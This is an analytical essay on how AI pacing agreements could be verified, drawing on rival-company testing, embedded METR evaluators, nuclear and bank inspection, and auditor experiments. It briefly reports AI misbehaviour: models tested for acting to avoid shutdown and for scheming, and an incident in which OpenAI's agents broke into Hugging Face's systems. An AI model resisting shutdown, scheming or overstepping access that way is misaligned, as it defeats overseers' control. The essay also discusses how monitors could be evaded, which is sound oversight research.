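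A and B might also collude. If both wanted to go a little over the cap, each company's visitors would notice, but each company would keep quiet because the other could expose it in return. Governments and the public would then read two reports that show no violations. Ehsan (2026) similarly argues in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that two dominant companies certifying each other's models through testing could keep smaller competitors out without making AI much safer. Collusion gets harder with each additional company that would have to stay silent, and harder still if the raw evidence goes to a neutral body.

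Finally, visitors may want to work for the host. They would spend months beside people who could hire them, in an industry that offers leading researchers enormous pay, and a visitor hoping for an offer from A has a reason not to report anything that would embarrass it. Forbidding A to hire B's visitors for a year or two afterwards could address this, but agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law, so the ban would need careful drafting.

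### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. This is the closest thing to a staff exchange that AI companies have completed, though no staff changed places. Each company used the other's models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and each relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results on 27 August 2025, under the shared title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

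Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations where they could help a user do harm, flatter the user, or act to avoid being shut down. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to talk them out of their rules, invented facts, or schemed. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions. They refused up to 70% of the questions on the test for invented facts, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong.

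These results are mildly encouraging for the idea of using rivals as inspectors. Anthropic published a finding that favoured a competitor, and neither company seems to have used the exercise to smear the other. But the stakes were low, since no agreement depended on the outcome. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better than the other's. The tests covered only models already on sale. Neither company saw the other's training records, chips or unreleased work, so neither could have noticed a secret training run.

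Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that same summer. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, but that it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A staff exchange would similarly need to keep inspections separate from commercial dealings, so that a business dispute does not end them.

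In 2026 the two companies tried to formalize the testing. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep data from the tests. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* notes that it would again have left out unreleased models.

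Accounts of what happened next differ. Rai describes the talks as continuing, AzerNEWS says it is unclear whether the companies finished the deal, and Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary, writes that they abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests one possible reason is that a tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company might also stay out to avoid receiving a written warning from a competitor, which would be damaging in court if it released the model anyway. These are guesses, but they would apply more strongly to visitors who can read code and attend meetings. If two companies could not agree on API access to products they already sell, a staff exchange will be much harder to negotiate.

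### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear power companies have inspected each other's plants for more than four decades. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO's early years, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant would threaten every company, because the public and the government would turn against nuclear power.

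INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks about every two years. The team combines INPO's own staff, some of them on loan from member companies, with experienced people from other companies' plants. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview staff and examine records. INPO then discusses the findings with the plant's management and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the reports and grades confidential, on the theory that people are more open about mistakes if the public will not read about them.

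INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. Much of its influence comes from embarrassment. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives everyone's grades, starting with the best plants, so those at the bottom had to sit through the list in front of their peers. Companies also have money at stake, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's evaluations into account. If a company still fails to improve, INPO can write to its board, suspend its membership or go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

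INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the chairman and the president soon left. Rees concludes that peer pressure depended on the regulator standing behind it. AI companies have no equivalent of the NRC, so a company that ignored its visitors' complaints would have less to fear.

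The industry's record did improve. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and in the 1990s stronger operators began buying weaker plants.

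INPO has serious limits as a model for pacing. Most of its members were regional monopolies when they founded it, so a visitor from Illinois could learn a better way to maintain pumps in Georgia without taking anyone's customers. INPO's teams assess how well people run known plants, so they don't have to search for hidden reactors, and the plants' managers mostly want to hear the findings. The teams also spread good practice between companies, which in AI research would speed up the work that a pacing agreement is meant to slow.

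Most importantly, a nuclear operator gains little from a competitor's restraint, while an AI company could take the lead by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down. AI companies do share risks to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model would bring restrictions on all of them. But a secret training run is not itself a disaster, and the company that conducts it may expect to benefit. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is evidence that competitors' employees can work as inspectors under a shared organisation, but weaker evidence that they could catch a company determined to cheat.

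### What job changes already reveal

AI companies already exchange staff in one sense, because researchers often move between them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the industry as a tightly connected ecosystem whose members hire from the same small pool. In one month of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Soon afterwards Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Any rival that read about her move learned something about OpenAI's priorities without sending a visitor or inspecting logs.

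Turnover makes a large secret project risky. Suppose that 10% of a company's researchers leave for rivals each year, or about 5% in six months, and that each decides independently. The chance that nobody leaves a project of 100 people in six months is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For a project of 20 people, it is about 36%. These figures are illustrative, and a company could reduce departures by paying the team unusually well. Visitors with access to budgets could look for groups with large retention bonuses and no departures, which would be worth asking about.

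Researchers who change companies don't necessarily reveal what they know, however. They usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and their new employer takes a legal risk if it asks too much. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Whatever the court decides, the case will probably make companies more careful about what they ask in interviews.

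The information newcomers do pass on is also dated and incomplete. They know about their own team up to their last day, and they may have left after a quarrel that biases what they say. B might learn from a new recruit that A had set aside an unusual number of chips in the spring, but B could not tell from this whether A had used them for a forbidden run. B's visitors could, however, use the information to decide which entries in A's scheduler to examine first.

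## Independent evaluators working inside a company

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, but they belong to an independent organisation rather than a rival. They can follow what the company does over time, whereas a researcher who changes jobs can only describe it as it was when they left. Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have worked this way at Anthropic, with laptops, office space and access to internal systems.

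### From a pledge to six people

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of outsiders to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require them to do the same. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised to match the commitment. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence".

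On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Each company promised controls on its own models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

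Those controls are meant to stop models from hacking into systems or helping people make biological and chemical weapons. The outsider doesn't have to look at how fast the company is training new models. The accord also doesn't require the outsider to work inside the company, so a company could presumably comply by hiring an auditor who visits once a year. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

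Under the voluntary accord, each company picks its own auditor, who answers to that company's board, and the companies meet only to set standards and best practices. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but the text doesn't provide for that. His other description, that they "have to self-police", is closer to what they signed. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes it, along with his view that the standards are "morally binding".

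Anthropic admitted METR's team two weeks later, in mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account to the public for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see a great deal and publish their evidence and conclusions.

### What METR may see and publish

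Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes as follows:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Only what a narrow investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Anything, except for redactions that they may publicly dispute |
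| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological attacks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

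The six METR researchers have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

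Press accounts differ on what the exceptions mean. NDTV and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe them as material METR is not allowed to see, whereas UA.News and CNA describe them as material Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. Both accounts may be true. The difference matters because METR can still consider evidence it is barred from publishing, but not evidence it has never seen.

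The exception for architecture could be a serious problem for a compute cap. If Anthropic counts a model's size as part of its architecture, METR can't use that size to check the compute figure from the chip logs, and has to trust the logs.

METR's right to publish is fairly strong. Infobae quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

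### The position in December 2026

On 3 December the signatories of the accord met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a commitment to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by the same day. The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. Each made the weaker promise that it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

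The White House statement's January deadline is for internal standards, although Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarises it as "minimum standards for AI oversight", which might suggest oversight from outside the companies. None of the dates in the statement concerns training runs, compute or the pace of development. The task force must report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the beginning of February, but its subject is the risks and opportunities of AI in general, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

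Less is public about OpenAI's terms than about Anthropic's. OpenAI told Reuters in October that it was not asking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. As described, this gives evaluators less than METR has at Anthropic, where it can argue that a redaction was unjustified. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but it did not name the developer. The effect of such a clause depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

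In his November essay, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory. They are one of five principles in his outline for a law on frontier AI, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. At present, Anthropic could end METR's access with some embarrassment, and a developer that never promised such access can do without evaluators. A law could require both to have them, but if it let each developer choose its own, the evaluators would still depend on the companies they examine.

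### What this access can verify

The best evidence of what METR can learn inside Anthropic comes from its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment began before the six people arrived, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has stressed that it was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It involved about fifteen interviews and a review of data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

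The evaluators learned things that no rival could have found out from Anthropic's products. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR was also confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. A pacing agreement would need similar information, because an inspector who knows when each run ended and how much compute it used can compare the run with a cap.

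METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed in private. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement would have given readers the wrong impression, though it was not exactly false.

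METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was harsher about the equivalent section of the February report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that the criticism has not yet led Anthropic to exclude METR.

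Embedded evaluators could check some promises that outsiders can't, such as the training delay that Amodei announced in November. METR's team arrived the month before, so it could in principle compare earlier planning documents with the run's actual start date. It could also inspect the records for the 14-day waiting period.

All of this concerns work that Anthropic has declared to METR or that its staff mention in conversation. METR's job was to assess risks, not to search for secret projects. It has the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, who probably have little reason to see invoices for rented chips, so it may struggle to notice a data centre that the company has hidden from its own safety staff. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. Employee-like access makes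 gaming a review harder, because more people would have to keep the secret.

METR's visits to OpenAI earlier in the year show how easily records can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. There is no sign that OpenAI withheld the transcripts on purpose. The researchers could tell that some were missing because they knew what the records of this incident should contain, but a project that was never recorded would leave no such gap for them to notice.

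Rivals would also see much less than METR does, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than it has over the embedded team. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi regrets that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, because one of METR's most alarming conclusions is that it saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

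McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable, and it applies to any pacing agreement. The details that would best convince a competitor that Anthropic has slowed down are often the ones that would help the competitor speed up. The competitor would therefore have to rely on METR's word, and would want to be sure of METR's independence.

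### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also has personal ties to the industry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI for three years before leaving in 2022. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. It would be hard to find competent evaluators with no such history.

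METR depends on developers more for access than for money. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and said that, apart from its redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

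Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In September, it named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, a choice that is hard to reconcile with that standard. Accenture, a consulting company, earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. In December 2025, it had announced a joint business group with Anthropic and said it would train about 30,000 of its people to use Claude. A damning report on Claude from Faculty would therefore hurt a product that its parent company helps to sell.

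The history of financial auditing suggests that Accenture's size is not enough to guarantee its independence, even though it takes in about $70 billion a year and could survive a quarrel with any one partner. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Although this was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, its auditors approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have to cover joint ventures as well as fees.

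Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and gave them less access and weaker rights to publish.

### The dispute over publication

In September, evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

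The negotiations that followed were difficult. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, despite their promises in September. The companies feared for their trade secrets and were also discussing how to stop evaluators from taking information to rivals. Another source said the problem is hard to settle through the wording of an agreement, because the information a company considers most valuable can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge how dangerous a model is.

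Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports. It had said in September that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that assessors should control their findings while companies protect sensitive information.

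By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. A week later it announced terms for METR that mostly meet the first of the letter's conditions. The day before that announcement, METR had publicly asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The outcome is encouraging, but Anthropic could have refused, and evaluators with weaker reputations have so far accepted less.

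### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents, and that six people who also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. He expected them to find real problems in the areas they reach and miss others. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models improve. John Strand, who owns another security company, called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week.

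Whether six people are enough depends on what they have to check. Company A has 200,000 declared chips and a six-month cap of 10^26 FLOP. A forbidden run needs at least 16,000 chips, so no more than 12 jobs of that size can run at once, and six people could check them all each week. Company A might try to disguise one large run as many small jobs, so the evaluators would also have to check which weights each job started from and whether many jobs feed the same model, but six people could still manage this.

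The same team would struggle to verify a ban on certain kinds of research. Suppose that A runs 5,000 experiments in a quarter and the evaluators have time to read 250 of them closely, chosen at random. A single forbidden experiment has a 5% chance of being among them. If A runs 20 forbidden experiments, the chance that the team reads at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Random sampling is therefore more likely to expose repeated cheating than an isolated breach, provided that the evaluators recognise a forbidden experiment when they read about it. With AI agents starting many of the experiments, the total could grow much faster than any team of evaluators.

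Krell also pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whereas Anthropic has six. Relative to the number of employees, however, METR's team at Anthropic is larger than the team of examiners at the bank JPMorgan Chase was in 2012. Anthropic has one METR evaluator for roughly 930 people, by the LinkedIn count of July 2026. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 resident examiners from its main federal regulator, or one for every 4,000 employees. Those examiners had far more legal power than METR has, but still missed one of the largest trading losses in history.

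### Resident bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic cite bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve keep examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners can demand any record, and the bank cannot choose them or send them away. Banks fund the OCC through compulsory fees. Industry money therefore need not compromise an inspector's independence if the company has no say over who gets it. Unlike METR, examiners keep most of their findings confidential.

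There is fairly good evidence that bank supervision reduces risk. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines an unintended drop in supervision. In 1983 the federal agency that supervised savings banks moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of the staff did not move with it, and for some time the savings banks in that region received fewer examinations. They grew faster, made riskier property loans and failed more often than similar banks elsewhere. The supervisors who left had not been based inside the banks, so the study supports examination in general more than it supports placing examiners inside banks.

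Inspectors who work inside a company risk capture, meaning that they come to see things as the company does. A clear case is Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. According to a 2004 Senate investigation, the lead examiner at Riggs from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering and had told his staff to keep a memorandum about the Pinochet accounts out of the OCC's electronic files. He then retired and took a senior job at Riggs. He denied acting improperly. Congress later required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they had supervised.

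Supervisors can be captured by the companies they oversee even without being offered jobs there. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor of finance, why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. He found a culture that discouraged disagreement and deferred to the banks, and one supervisor told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. A few years later Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court threw out her claim on legal grounds. In her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, colleagues talk at length about how to avoid antagonising the bank.

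JPMorgan's loss of about $6.2 billion in 2012, known as the "London Whale" affair, was more a case of examiners seeing too little. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had told the OCC little about the portfolio behind the loss. Early that year the bank stopped sending some routine reports on the unit that held the portfolio, and the OCC did not ask for them until newspapers had written about the trades. The examiners relied on what the bank sent them and did not check whether it was complete.

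Unlike the bank examiners, METR can publish, so outsiders may notice if its reports become gentler over the years. But its staff have no legal right to be at Anthropic, and they work in a small profession where Anthropic is an attractive employer. Two remedies from banking would be easy to copy. Evaluators could rotate, as the OCC's lead examiners at large banks do after about five years, and they could face a waiting period before taking a job with the company. A team that looks for missing records, as well as examining those it has received, would address the JPMorgan problem.

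### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) directly tested what makes an auditor honest. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

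The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the trial changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent technicians revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
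- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

Audits under the old system were largely unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

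Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring better people. Because the trial introduced the changes together, it cannot reliably show how much each contributed.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic has one of the four features, since METR takes no fee from the company. But Anthropic chose METR, no second team repeats METR's measurements, and METR is not rewarded for accuracy. Faculty's independence is more doubtful, because its parent has a business interest in the company that selected it.

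A neutral body could assign evaluators to AI companies at random every year or two and pay them from a fund to which every developer contributes, so that no evaluator would owe its appointment to the company it examines. This would be difficult because few organisations are competent to do the work, but it could be done if three or four qualified. Anthropic would have to give up its right to choose its evaluators and trust newcomers with its secrets more quickly than it does now.

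Repeating the measurements is probably the more practical reform. A second team could answer one question, such as how much compute company A used for training in the last quarter, from the same raw logs without seeing the first team's result. If the two answers differed by more than a few per cent, someone would have to explain why. The method suits a compute cap because the teams would have numbers to compare. It would be less useful for an assessment like METR's of how much AI speeds up research, since METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and two honest teams could easily disagree.

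In Gujarat, the auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could order a factory to close, so factories had a reason to pollute less once the readings were accurate. METR's reports go to the public and to Anthropic. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken a pacing agreement, the immediate consequences would be bad publicity and any response from Anthropic's rivals.

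## Inspectors sent by a rival state

The White House accord and Anthropic's terms for METR bind only American companies. Even if METR confirmed that every American developer had slowed down, those developers would know no more about what DeepSeek or Alibaba was training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

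In *America First*, mtslive argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could pace AI without China's agreement. It probably could for a short delay. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within a six-month lead, but a six-month cap on training would use up the whole lead. For a longer delay, American companies would want evidence of what Chinese companies were doing. Amodei wrote in September that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

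### When the host government may be helping to cheat

Suppose company A is American and company B is Chinese. If both were American, their government could punish either one for lying to inspectors. But if the Chinese government wants B to cheat, it could order the electricity company to supply false meter readings, or bring espionage charges against an employee who talked to the American inspectors. American inspectors at B therefore couldn't treat official Chinese records as independent evidence, and Chinese inspectors at A would have the same problem with American records.

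The inspectors may also be spies. A would have to assume that anything a Chinese inspector read would reach the Chinese government, and possibly B. If a visitor from an American rival copied A's files, A could sue, but it would have little chance of recovering anything from a foreign state. Arms inspectors also usually have diplomatic immunity, so the host can expel them but not prosecute them.

A government can compare what its inspectors see with satellite images and intercepted messages, which no company can do. It can also offer the other side something in return for access, such as lower tariffs.

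### Whole-lab inspection

The most ambitious proposal for such visits, published in AI Frontiers in August 2026, is whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site in each other's frontier companies and data centres. They could examine the hardware, question employees, and read messages, work logs, code and records of computing jobs. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security does, but could not change anything. The article claims that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would have plenty of records to examine. AI systems would search the records for possible violations, and people would follow up.

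To enforce a ban on autonomous AI research, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those jobs were meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents may work without people, track how much compute the company uses to run models internally, and make sure no AI can start a training run or release a model.

The proposal also covers post-training, which a cap on pre-training misses. Inspectors would measure how much more capable a model became during post-training and could forbid its release if the gain was too large. They would also check which skills the training data targeted and allow only certain purposes, such as safety, medicine and writing code that a computer can prove correct. Allowing training on provably correct code seems risky, because a model that gets better at proving code correct probably gets better at programming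 in general, including the programming needed to build its successor.

### Whether existing technology is enough

The AI Frontiers article argues that human inspectors could do the monitoring now. It is responding to people who think a slowdown must wait for chips that can report what they are computing without revealing any secrets. Today's chips can't do this securely against a state that owns them, because the state could extract their secret keys or use a laser to alter their memory. Scher and colleagues partly agree with the article. They expect secure monitoring chips to take another two to five years and want inspectors on site until then. Chips that nobody could monitor well enough would have to be switched off.

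The claim is fairly convincing for large training runs at known sites. At most a dozen jobs in each fleet are big enough to break A and B's six-month cap of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors who can read the code and question the engineers should be able to tell what each job is.

But a state that can attack a chip with a laser can also falsify a database, and giving inspectors read-only access doesn't stop B from doing so. Inspectors would need some evidence that B does not control, such as readings from their own power meters and their own count of the chips.

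The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, works in a similar way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools and found that much of their value comes from combining them. The agency compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information, such as news reports and intelligence from other states, so a state trying to deceive it has to make all three agree.

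Research is harder to check than training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the creation of a new model than to be sure that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as designing its successor. They could treat this as a problem for later because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up research much. It is no longer a problem for later if METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026.

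Inspectors would now have to follow the work of AI agents as well as people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B's staff and agents produce ten million messages and log entries a day, and that a search tool wrongly flags one in 10,000. That would leave 1,000 false alarms a day, which 50 inspectors could just about handle at 20 each. But the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of inspectors, and if the agents' output grew tenfold, the inspectors would need a much better tool or ten times the staff.

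Existing technology is therefore probably good enough to check compliance with a compute cap at declared sites, but I would not say the same of a ban on autonomous research.

### Whether the secrets leak anyway

AI Frontiers also argues that inspectors would reveal little that rivals cannot already get. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and describe breakthroughs on company message boards. A foreign state can bribe or threaten employees, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware. If a country tried to race ahead, its rival would therefore get its methods anyway.

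There is some evidence for this. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training other models on their answers to copy their abilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, according to Business Standard. But distillation copies a model's abilities without revealing how its developer built it. A company that already had Anthropic's methods would have less need to collect Claude's answers.

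If secrets leaked as freely as the article suggests, one might also expect Chinese developers to have caught up. They are still some months behind, but this is weak evidence because American export controls also leave them with fewer chips. Theft is slow and incomplete, and a thief, unlike an inspector, can't ask the engineers what a piece of code does.

A compute cap would make these secrets more valuable. If neither company may use more than 10^26 FLOP, the one with better methods will have the better model, and B could use what it learned from A without breaking any rule. The loss would matter less under an agreement that also stopped research, at least until the agreement ended.

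### MIRI's embedded auditors

The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty covers work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. A technical body set up by the treaty would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 16,000 chips today would take about 5,300 chips next year and 1,800 the year after. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects unless the research behind this trend stopped.

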